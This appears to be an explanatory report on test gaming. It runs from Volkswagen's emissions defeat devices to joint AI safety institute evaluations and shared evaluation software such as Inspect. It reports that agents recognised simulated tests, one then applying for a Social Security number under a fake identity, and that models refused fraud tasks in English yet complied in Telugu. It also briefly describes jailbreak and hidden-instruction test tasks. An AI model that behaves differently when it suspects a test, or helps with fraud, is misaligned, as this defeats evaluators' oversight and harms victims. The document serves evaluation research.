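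Carmakers knew the driving pattern in advance, and the rules gave them a lot of freedom to prepare the car. They could measure its rolling resistance on an unusually smooth track and start the test with a fully charged battery. They could also declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the laboratory's measurement. Low figures became more valuable as European countries began to tax cars by their official emissions, and in 2009 the EU set targets for each manufacturer's fleet, with fines for missing them.

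The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, compared the official figures with the fuel drivers used. It drew on fuel logs, leasing companies' records and magazine tests, which eventually covered more than a million cars. The results below come from successive editions of its study, whose data and methods changed somewhat, so small differences between years mean little.

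| Year of new cars | Fuel use on the road above the official figure | Actual use of a car rated at 5 litres per 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 9% | 5.5 litres |
| 2011 | about 25% | 6.3 litres |
| 2013 | 38% | 6.9 litres |
| 2014 | 40% | 7.0 litres |
| 2015 | 42% | 7.1 litres |
| 2016 | 42% | 7.1 litres |
| 2017 | 39% | 7.0 litres |

The test's error grew over time, which made it harder for buyers and regulators to correct for than a constant error would have been. The official average for new cars in the EU fell from about 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015, a drop of nearly 30%. Adding the ICCT's figure for the gap between official and on-road emissions in each year gives roughly 185 and 170 grams, a drop of only 8%.

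The test's driving pattern hardly changed in that time, so its gentleness alone cannot explain the growth. The ICCT attributed most of the growth to carmakers' increasing use of the leeway the test allowed. New technology also contributed. For instance, systems that switch off the engine when a car stops save more fuel on the NEDC than in most real driving, because the car stands still for nearly a quarter of the test.

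The replacement, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), came out of the 1998 agreement. The laboratory test is longer and faster, covering 23 kilometres in 30 minutes at up to 131 kilometres an hour, and has stricter rules for preparing the car. The EU applied it to new models from September 2017 and to nearly all new cars a year later. Japan adopted a version, but the United States still uses its own test cycles, as the agreement allows. The ICCT found that cars new in 2018 used about 8% more fuel on the road than their WLTP figures. By 2022 the gap had grown to 14%, so the better test reduced the problem but did not remove the incentive behind it.

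### Volkswagen

Most of the tactics that carmakers used on the NEDC were legal. But both American and European law banned defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine.

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, which limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs, to 0.07 grams per mile (about 43 milligrams per kilometre). Europe still allowed 180 milligrams per kilometre at the time. The company admitted in its 2017 plea agreement that supervisors had realised they could not design an engine that would meet the American limit and still attract enough customers, so its engineers turned to software.

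In an emissions test on rollers, a car's wheels turn but its steering wheel hardly moves, and the car follows a speed pattern that regulators have published. According to the EPA, Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect tests. Security researchers later analysed the engine code and found that it compared the distance travelled over time with stored curves for the official tests. While the car stayed close to a curve, the emission controls worked fully. When it strayed, the software switched to a mode that cleaned the exhaust much less.

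The ICCT found this by accident. It expected diesels sold in America to be clean because the limits there were stricter, and it wanted to show European regulators that clean diesels were possible. It commissioned West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013 with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

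The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and that December it began recalling nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. They and the EPA then made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in early September 2015, and the EPA made it public on 18 September.

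The company soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, some 8.5 million of them in Europe. Fewer than 600,000 were in the United States, counting a later group with larger engines. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within a week. In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay about $20 billion, including the cost of buying back cars, or more than $30,000 per affected car. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018 over 10.7 million cars sold worldwide, or less than €100 per car.

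European authorities had been slow to investigate. The European Commission's own research centre had reported in 2011 that diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry later criticised both the Commission and national governments for failing to enforce the ban on defeat devices. Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads, which has no fixed pattern for software to recognise. The rules at first let diesels emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in this test, but the EU has since tightened the allowance. Since 2020, national authorities have had to check a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

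### A test that decides who can sell

Volkswagen's fraud could succeed while every government kept to the agreed test. Germany's approval authority could run the NEDC exactly as the regulation described, other countries could accept the result as the 1958 agreement required, and the cars would still pass. The payoff tables leave this out because their only players are governments. A pass opened the market in every country that recognised it, so mutual recognition made cheating more profitable for a carmaker. It also gave the other governments less reason to run their own checks.

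The divergence between the two systems was costly, but it helped expose the fraud. If the United States had adopted Europe's looser limits, the ICCT would have had no reason to look for clean American diesels. With a single approval system, one authority's failure to investigate could have gone unnoticed for longer. This is a reasonable argument for governments to keep some tests of their own, even if carmakers' estimates of what divergence costs them are accurate.

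An inspector who audits records can catch a laboratory that invented chemical data, but an audit might not have exposed Volkswagen's software, because the records of the cars' laboratory tests could be accurate. Regulators needed to measure emissions under conditions that the software would not detect as a test. AI evaluators may need to do the same, since some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and a developer whose sales depend on the result will have little reason to look for the difference.

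## The joint testing exercises of the AI safety institutes

The institutes in the Network have tested the same AI models together three times, and published the exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Each time they were more interested in why their scores differed than in the scores themselves.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed: two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
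| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests | Fraud and data leaks; hacking |
| Languages | English, plus 14 languages for general knowledge | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Attempts per task | Not reported | Mostly one | One; ten for hacking |

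### A wrong score in the pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they met weekly and prepared their findings for the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They knew both tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they only wanted to practise testing together.

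For GSM8K, each team showed the model eight solved problems before each question and asked it to write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The scores still differed, at 96.4% in the American tests, 94.8% in the British tests and 89.9% in the Singaporean tests.

The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. One was the token limit, which caps how much text a model can produce (a token is a word or part of a word). The other was parsing, in which a program searches the model's text for its final answer. If the limit cuts the model off before it reaches an answer, or the program picks out the wrong number, a correct solution counts as a mistake. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

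GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the correction turned about 83 wrong answers into right ones. The error rate Singapore measured fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the mistakes it had attributed to the model came from its own set-up. A team working alone would have had little reason to question a score of 89.9%.

The corrected British score is still 1.6 points below the American one, a difference of about 21 questions. The teams' margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points) match one standard error for a test of this size, so the gap is about two standard errors if the results are independent. Both teams asked the same questions, so chance is a less likely explanation than that calculation suggests. The British team apparently used different solved problems, which may explain the gap.

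On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples, and the score was 77.5. The American team gave no examples but asked the model to write out its reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and the score was 82.7.

This score, called F1, combines precision (*P*, the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the reference answer) with recall (*R*, the share of words in the reference answer that are also in the model's answer). The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the reference answer is "Normandy" and the model writes "Normandy in France", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is only 0.5, although the answer is right. Telling the model to use as few words as possible can therefore raise its score without making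 it any better at reading.

Nobody had a reason to defend Singapore's low score on GSM8K, so the teams could agree as soon as they found the fault. But all three SQuAD2.0 scores were legitimate. One institute may want to know what users get when they ask a simple question, and another what the model can do at its best. A government that required a score of 80 would have passed the model on the American figure and failed it on the other two. The teams reported the range of scores across different prompts, which is honest but leaves a regulator to decide which score to use.

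### Translation and grading

Nine members took part in the second exercise to find out whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) dates the exercise to 10 February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

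Singapore led the exercise and ran the models in all ten languages. The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions). The members translated the set into the other nine languages, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts, then graded the replies using Singapore's guide, with each institute taking one to three languages. They judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and they did worst on jailbreaks.

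Some of the differences came from the translations. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Another asked it to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay version spelled it "Helo", and the model refused because there is no such English word.

The models also often did not reply in the language of the prompt. In one of the Japanese tests, 62% of the replies were in English, and one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. The scores for those languages therefore depend partly on how well a model's English safeguards work.

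Even a perfectly translated prompt can have a different correct answer in another country. One prompt treated T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese replies, and under Canadian law the copyright had expired at the start of 2016. Reproducing the poem would have been harmless in Canada but possibly a copyright violation elsewhere.

The institutes then compared two ways of grading. A third AI model graded every reply, and people checked its verdicts. The model and the people disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Japan's team published detailed counts for 400 Japanese prompts.

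| | Acceptable according to the AI grader | Acceptable according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 359 (89.8%) | 319 (79.8%) |
| Model 2 | 389 (97.3%) | 370 (92.5%) |

The replies are identical in both columns, but replacing the AI grader with people lowers Model 1's score by ten points and widens the gap between the models from 7.5 points to nearly 13. The AI grader missed 40 of the 81 replies from Model 1 that people found unacceptable. Across the exercise, its most common mistake was to accept replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. If one country used the AI grader and another used people, the same model would look considerably safer in the first country.

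The human graders did not always agree either. Korea's four reviewers often differed, and sometimes a reviewer judged the same reply differently the second time. When a model gave similar advice in English and French on disabling copyright protection, only the English grader thought it too vague to be useful. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies, so the graders could account for up to a fifth. Disagreement between people and the AI grader may also be higher than reported, because the people could see the AI's verdict while they worked.

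Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This was the only part of the exercise where separate institutes ran what was supposed to be the same test, but the main findings do not include how much their results differed from Singapore's.

### Agents and their settings

The third exercise moved from chat to agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises it. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led the half on hacking. The members released their first results in July 2025. The full report followed later that year, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, and appeared in a research archive in January 2026.

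In Singapore's half, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks the user had bad intentions, and in others the user was innocent but an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent read. The rest could cause harm only if the agent was careless. France and Kenya contributed new tasks. In one from Kenya, the agent had to pose as an employee of the phone company Safaricom and send a customer to a fake website to change a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu.

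Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average and Model B about 23%. But a pass could mean refusing a harmful request or completing a harmless one, which makes the scores hard to compare across languages. Model B, for instance, did better on leaks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi results suspected the model was just worse at following an attacker's instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

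Even the English totals differ within the exercise. Canada's team gives Model A's English pass rate as 57.1% and Korea's team gives 59.5%, and neither explains the difference. The teams may have used different rules for counting tasks that graders marked "not applicable".

Two AI graders disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, a higher rate than for most languages in the second exercise. An agent's actions are harder to judge than a chat reply, but part of the increase may come from a better method, because Singapore this time kept the AI's verdicts off the sheet that the human graders used.

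The hacking half was closer to a laboratory experiment. The British and Australian teams ran it with the EU's AI Office, whose role the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. They gave two openly available models 40 tasks from a test called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called Intercode. They began with ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7, then changed one setting at a time.

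Temperature controls how random a model's output is. A model gives every possible next token a probability. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them so they add up to one. Suppose a model has only two options, with probabilities 80% and 20% at temperature 1. The more likely option's probability rises to 93% at 0.55 and falls to 77% at 1.15. An agent chooses thousands of tokens during a task, so small changes can add up.

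On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score by 39%. The model tried a much wider variety of actions, but they were less useful. Model F's score hardly changed, probably because its other settings already prevented it from choosing very unlikely tokens. Two institutes can therefore report the same temperature and still sample a model's output differently. In the other half of the exercise, Korea tested Model A at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant effect on safety.

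UK AISI's summary of these hacking results states that Model F got worse and Model E was largely unaffected, but the detailed results consistently show the reverse. The models are anonymised, so an outsider would struggle to catch the mistake without the full report.

The token limit, which had helped distort Singapore's mathematics score, had little effect on Cybench. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling it to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. The teams also used the finished attempts to calculate how many would have succeeded under lower limits. The gains had levelled off before 1 million tokens, so Model E mostly wasted the tokens it used beyond that point.

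The number of attempts mattered far more, because evaluators can score repeated attempts in different ways. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. The model gets credit for all 45 if one success is enough, but for none if it has to succeed every time. The scoring rule alone therefore changes its score by 57 percentage points, and Model E's by 49. The first rule makes sense for judging the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and the second for judging a product that has to be reliable.

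Removing tools had less effect than the teams expected. When they took away the tool for running Python programs, they left Python installed, and the agents ran it from the command line instead. Success rates fell only slightly, but Model F's token use on Intercode rose about 120-fold and Model E's about 13-fold. Under a much tighter token limit, the same change could have reduced success rates much more. Testing one setting at a time can easily miss interactions like this one between tool access and token limits.

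Prompts that told the agents to reason step by step did not help either. Model E's average on Intercode fell from 67.5% with the basic prompt to about 62%, though the teams' statistical analysis found no reliable effect from prompts overall. The choice of test mattered much more, as Model E scored 10.5% on Cybench with the same basic prompt. Agreeing on a set of tasks would therefore do more to make hacking scores comparable than agreeing on any of the settings the teams tried.

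But institutes that share a set of tasks also share its faults, so they could all agree on a score that is too low. One Intercode task told the agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Another required a download that the test environment blocked, and both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

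### Models that notice the test

Some agents realised that they were in a simulation. One of them created a fake identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, then remarked that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly". In the English-language tests, the testers noticed at least two cases like this for Model A and five for Model B, or about 1% and 3% of the tasks. There may have been more, since an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

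Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and lowered the cars' emissions during them. This agent seems instead to have behaved worse when tested, perhaps because it treated the test as harmless to people. Evaluators therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer, so they can't correct for it by subtracting a few points from its score.

It also makes scores from different institutes harder to compare. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the fraudulent requests that it believes are real, but only 60% of those that it believes are simulated. If it recognizes 5% of one institute's tasks as simulated, it will refuse 88.5% of the requests there. If it recognizes half of another institute's tasks as simulated, it will refuse 75%. The two scores would differ by 13.5 points because one institute built more convincing tasks, even if both used the same model, temperature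 and grading rules.

The July 2025 tasks had some obvious flaws. For example, a simulated version of GitHub, the software site, rejected a common search command that works on the real one. The institutes concluded that more realistic tools would help, although some agents seemed to notice the simulation even without such clues. The institutes did not count how often agents remarked on the simulation in languages other than English, so nobody can tell whether test awareness explains any of the differences between languages.

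Using the same public tasks everywhere could make the problem worse, because models may learn to recognise them from their training data. Institutes could reduce that risk by writing new tasks in a common format, but they would have to show that the new tasks were equally difficult and convincing.

### Taking part without a ranking

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third exercise's main focus as "improving testing methods, not ranking models". The members replaced the models' names with letters. In the second exercise, they had named the two models but had not revealed which scores belonged to which model.

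This probably made it easier to take part. Mistral Large comes from a French company, and France could help to test it without publishing a bad score for a national champion. Singapore also had little to lose by publishing its original mistake on GSM8K. In terms of the payoff tables, *g* was small because no company could lose sales and no government had to act on the results. However, none of the institutes gives this as a reason for the design.

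The focus on method did not bring in every member. The American institute helped to lead the pilot in November 2024 but is not among the participants in the exercises of February and July 2025, and the published accounts do not explain why. The US remained in the Network, and according to NIST (2026) the US centre hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. It also contributed indirectly to the July 2025 exercise, in which the teams testing hacking used a version of Cybench that it had built.

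Three institutes ran the pilot's tests with advice from other members, while all nine remaining members took part in each of the later exercises. The pilot, like the later exercises, concentrated on method, so that focus alone cannot explain the increase in participation. The need for native speakers is a more obvious reason, at least for the work on languages.

The members did not take part on equal terms. Kenya's institute graded and analysed the Kiswahili replies in the second exercise, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds no record that it had direct access to the models. Singapore ran the tests and built the grading tools. The paper classes this as "extractive collaboration". Kenya had more influence over the third exercise, to which it contributed tasks and some of the hacking analysis. Kenya could still gain from joining on Singapore's terms, just as a government in the game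 with rival favourites does better by using the other's method than by working alone.

### Easier to agree, still free to leave

The exercises have made it easier for institutes to use the same methods. For instance, a new team can download the translated prompts from the second exercise and check its set-up for the faults that earlier teams found. The pilot's organisers also suggested that teams write down their methods before testing, which would prevent some disagreements and make others easier to trace.

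None of this obliges an institute to use the shared tasks or settings in its own work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members at the San Diego meeting agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable, but left open how much information evaluators should share. The Network's later guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls for consistent scoring but allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of a test, so all three institutes could keep their own SQuAD2.0 prompts.

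UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that after meeting in Seoul in July the members planned to agree on further best practices, particularly for agents, but it does not mention a fourth joint exercise. The American and British governments' assessment of Kimi K3 that month was a separate project.

Singapore's mistake was found because three teams willingly shared their code and logs with one another. The same kind of check could expose an institute that had deliberately put too little effort into elicitation. But that institute would first have to hand over its logs, and no member can force it to.

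## Inspect and other open-source evaluation software

Some of the trouble in the joint exercises came from the programs that ran the tests, not from the tests or the models. Singapore's low mathematics score in the pilot, for instance, came from a token limit and a faulty parser. Institutes can avoid many discrepancies like this by running the same program. In May 2024 the UK institute released one, Inspect, which anyone can use and change for free. Other evaluators, including the US centre, have since adopted it, although no agreement required them to.

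### From a task to a log

The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes every evaluation, or "task", as having three parts. A dataset is a table in which each row has an input for the model and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. A solver is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. A scorer compares that answer with the target.

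An older version of the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect documentation uses the Sally-Anne test as an example. Psychologists use this test to check whether children understand that others can hold false beliefs. In one row of the dataset, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must predict where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step and answer, then to criticise and revise that answer. The model can phrase "the pantry" in many ways, so the scorer uses a model to judge whether the answer matches the target.

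Inspect logs every run, including the prompts, replies and scores, and provides a log viewer. Someone who doubts a score can open the log and see whether the model was wrong, ran out of tokens, or gave a correct answer that the scorer missed.

Testing agents takes more setup. In another example, an agent runs commands on a practice computer to find a "flag", a hidden string of text. A bad command could damage the tester's own machine, so Inspect runs the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Inspect copies in the files for each challenge, limits each attempt to 30 messages and three submissions, and passes the agent if its answer contains the flag. The sandbox also makes the test portable, because it provides the same software on any computer that runs the test.

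The three parts are separate, so a tester can replace the model or the scorer without changing anything else. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 evaluations ready to run.

When the UK AI Security Institute introduced an add-on for hacking tests, it said that without common code, every team rebuilds the same infrastructure, struggles to understand other teams' work, and produces results that are hard for others to reproduce. With common code, one institute can send another the whole test instead of a description. If their scores still differ, they can rule out the parser and concentrate on the settings, the copy of the model each used, and chance.

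### Who uses Inspect

When the institute released Inspect, its chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped the platform would become "a building block for AI Safety Institutes, research organisations, and academia", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*.

The US centre, CAISI, is the most important adopter. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes Inspect as the framework the centre uses to run its evaluations. CAISI also used Inspect to build a system that searches transcripts for signs of cheating. In May 2026 it reported that it had used Inspect's built-in agent to test a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

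In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reported that other government institutions had also adopted Inspect. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) said that several other national institutes use it. Neither source names these institutions, so it is hard to tell how many of the Network's ten members are among them.

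METR, a private non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built a cloud platform on top of it. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that tests models for deception, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. It switched no later than early 2025, since the UK institute was still called the AI Safety Institute at the time.

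Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* acknowledges that moving Apollo's existing tests to Inspect might take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo would also lose control over the design, and it preferred parts of its own software. But it expected Inspect to provide features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken it months to build. It had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software. Apollo called Inspect a "Schelling point" (a focal point) and expected the benefits to grow as more developers used it.

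There is less evidence that large AI developers use Inspect. The UK institute mentions companies among Inspect's users but names no large developer. Inspect Evals includes capability tests from Google DeepMind, which shows that a developer's tests can run on Inspect, but not that the developer itself uses Inspect to run them.

### Moonshot, AITE and the academic tools

Singapore released its own tool, Moonshot, in the same month. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024), a law firm's note, dates the open trial version to 31 May 2024. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023) combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and has a web interface for people who do not write code.

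Moonshot is mainly for companies that build products on language models, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designed the current version to run automatically whenever a company updates its software. Its tests cover made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A bank that uses Moonshot and an institute that uses Inspect rarely need to compare results, so the tools' incompatibility matters little. The Network's 2026 guidance mentions both tools without recommending one over the other.

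NIST announced the US government's platform, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026. Inspect is a program that testers run on their own computers, whereas AITE is a service. Organisations submit either a model or a dataset with a task, and NIST runs the models on data that their developers have never seen. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tasks are controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), with 641 trials; checking variations in the human genome, with 10,000 trials; and recognising emergencies in images, with 3,000 trials.

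AITE solves a problem that free software cannot, which is how to use a private test set without risking a leak. Drawing on eight months of running Inspect Evals, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) complained in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* that there was no standard way to do this. One solution is for a single host to keep the data and publish every result, as AITE does, but participants then depend on the host. If NIST closed AITE, nobody else could carry on with the hidden data, while users of Inspect already have the code. AITE is also small so far, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new tasks.

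Universities and volunteers had built shared tools before governments did. The best known are the Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, and Stanford's HELM. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated why its public leaderboard disagreed with published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Scores depended on the code used to run the exam. Falcon 40B scored higher than Meta's LLaMA 65B on the Harness (52.7% to 48.8%), but lower on HELM (57.1% to 63.7%) and with the exam creators' own code (55.8% to 63.6%).

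The programs used the same questions but scored the answers differently. The creators' code compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, while the Harness compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer. Both methods are defensible, and someone who had used only one program would have had no reason to suspect that the ranking depended on which one they used.

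### Why institutes wait for one another

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analyses network effects in markets for competing products. *Network Externalities* (Page and Lopatka, 1997) separates direct effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, such as the larger choice of software for a popular computer. Inspect has both, because its users can exchange tests and logs, and each new user may add tests and report bugs.

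Suppose ten institutes each have their own tool, which is worth 2 to them whatever the others do. A common tool is worth 1 to an institute for each other institute that uses it, and an institute loses 2 by switching.

| Other institutes using the common tool | Payoff from switching to it | Payoff from keeping one's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 |

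An institute switches to the common tool once at least five others have, so none will be the first to switch, and none will go back alone once everybody uses it. Universal use and no use are therefore both stable, even though every institute gets 7 in one and only 2 in the other.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) whether users would get stuck in the worse outcome. If users all know that they all prefer the new tool, they need not get stuck, because the first can switch knowing that the rest will follow. Doubt about whether the others will follow holds them back. Suppose an institute believes there is a probability *p* that all the others will follow it, and that otherwise none will. Switching is then worth 7*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 2 only if *p* is above 4/9. If all ten institutes put the probability at 40%, they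 all wait for one another, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied users who switch one after another. The first to switch bear most of the burden because they spend the longest time with few others using the new tool, and this also produces inertia. But those who stay with the old tool may be "stranded" as others leave it, so a few early departures can also set off a rush to the new tool that leaves users worse off overall.

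A committee can prevent both mistakes by agreeing before anyone moves. Alternatively, one party can commit itself and hope that others follow. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares the two approaches and finds the committee slower but more likely to succeed. With Inspect, the UK institute committed itself first, and others followed without the Network having to choose a tool.

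It could do this partly because Inspect is useful even to a lone user, which the table leaves out. If the common tool is worth 2 to an institute that is its only user, the same as a tool of its own, an institute will switch once three others have. If it is worth more than 4 to a lone user, an institute will switch without waiting for anyone. By its own account, Apollo wanted both Inspect's features and the benefits of using the same tool as others. To the extent that evaluators chose Inspect only because it was the best program, its spread is weak evidence of network effects.

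Early luck can also decide which tool wins, as the economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In Arthur's model, users arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer tool A and half prefer tool B, but all of them value a tool more when others already use it. Suppose that users value their favourite at 2 more than the other tool, and each earlier user of a tool adds 1 to its value. While neither tool is more than two users ahead, everyone picks their favourite, and the lead moves up or down as if by coin tosses. Once a tool is three ahead, even users who prefer its rival choose it, so the rival can't catch up. Each tool starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first user prefers A, A's chance rises to two thirds.

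### Lock-in and the freedom to copy

When all ten institutes share the tool, each gets 9 from its nine fellow users. An institute that switches to its own tool by itself loses that 9 and another 2 from switching, so it must value its own tool above 11. If five others switch with it, it keeps five fellow users and only needs to value its tool above 6. The four left behind would then have three fellow users each, and would probably follow. A large member with loyal partners can therefore break up the arrangement even if no member would leave by itself.

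Economists disagree about how often this kind of lock-in preserves a bad choice. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. A rival layout by August Dvorak never caught on, although US Navy experiments had suggested that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days.

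*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the evidence and found that the Navy experiments were poorly controlled and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably run them. A later US government trial, in 1956, found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that much worse standards would last, because the owner of a better one could profit by paying users to switch. Keeping an old standard is reasonable when switching would cost more than it gains.

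If the ten institutes all moved together to a better common tool, they would keep their fellow users and lose 2 each by switching, so the move would be worthwhile if the new tool was better by more than 2. An institute moving alone would need an improvement of more than 11. The dispute is about improvements between 2 and 11. In David's account, users stay stuck in that range, while Liebowitz and Margolis expect an entrepreneur to see a profit in moving them. There may be no such entrepreneur here, because evaluation software is mostly free and has few buyers.

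Users of open-source software have an easier way out, though. They can fork it, which means copying the code and developing their own version. The licences for Inspect and Moonshot both permit this. A new fork of Inspect can run the existing tests and open the existing logs, so its users at first lose almost none of the benefit of sharing the software, but they lose more as the two versions diverge.

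Converters also make it easier to join a shared tool, but they make it easier to leave too. Inspect users can run tests from another framework, Harbor, by installing a small package. If converters cut the cost of switching from 2 to 0.5, an institute will join once three others have, but an institute leaving by itself needs to value its own tool at only 9.5 instead of 11. If a converter also preserves two thirds of the benefit the institute got from sharing a tool with the others, that threshold falls to 3.5.

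Free code and converters therefore make it easier for evaluators to adopt a common tool, but they also weaken the argument that nobody will leave it. A departure does little damage if the evaluator that leaves can still exchange tests with everyone else, and the right to leave may encourage evaluators to join. Apollo's fear of losing control would have been a stronger objection if Apollo could not have copied the code and developed its own version.

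So far, copying has helped tests spread. The institutes used Cybench in their third joint exercise, and the US centre based its version on the public one in Inspect Evals, according to a UK institute researcher quoted by Arcadia Impact.

Forking also reduces the rivalry over whose tool everyone uses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think wide adoption of Inspect would give British firms "a distinct advantage", because those firms could draw on people trained on it and work with its developers. Another government might reasonably object, but it can hire its own developers and copy any code the British developers write.

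But each user of the shared code is tempted to let others pay for it, as with the metre. Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, maintained the Inspect Evals collection under contract to the UK institute. In September 2025 it asked for funding for three full-time staff, but a new contract paid for only 1.2, fewer than before. Government employees in London and Washington were relying on the collection at the time. Arcadia asked private donors for $50,000 and received it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 from a grant-making budget and wrote that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions.

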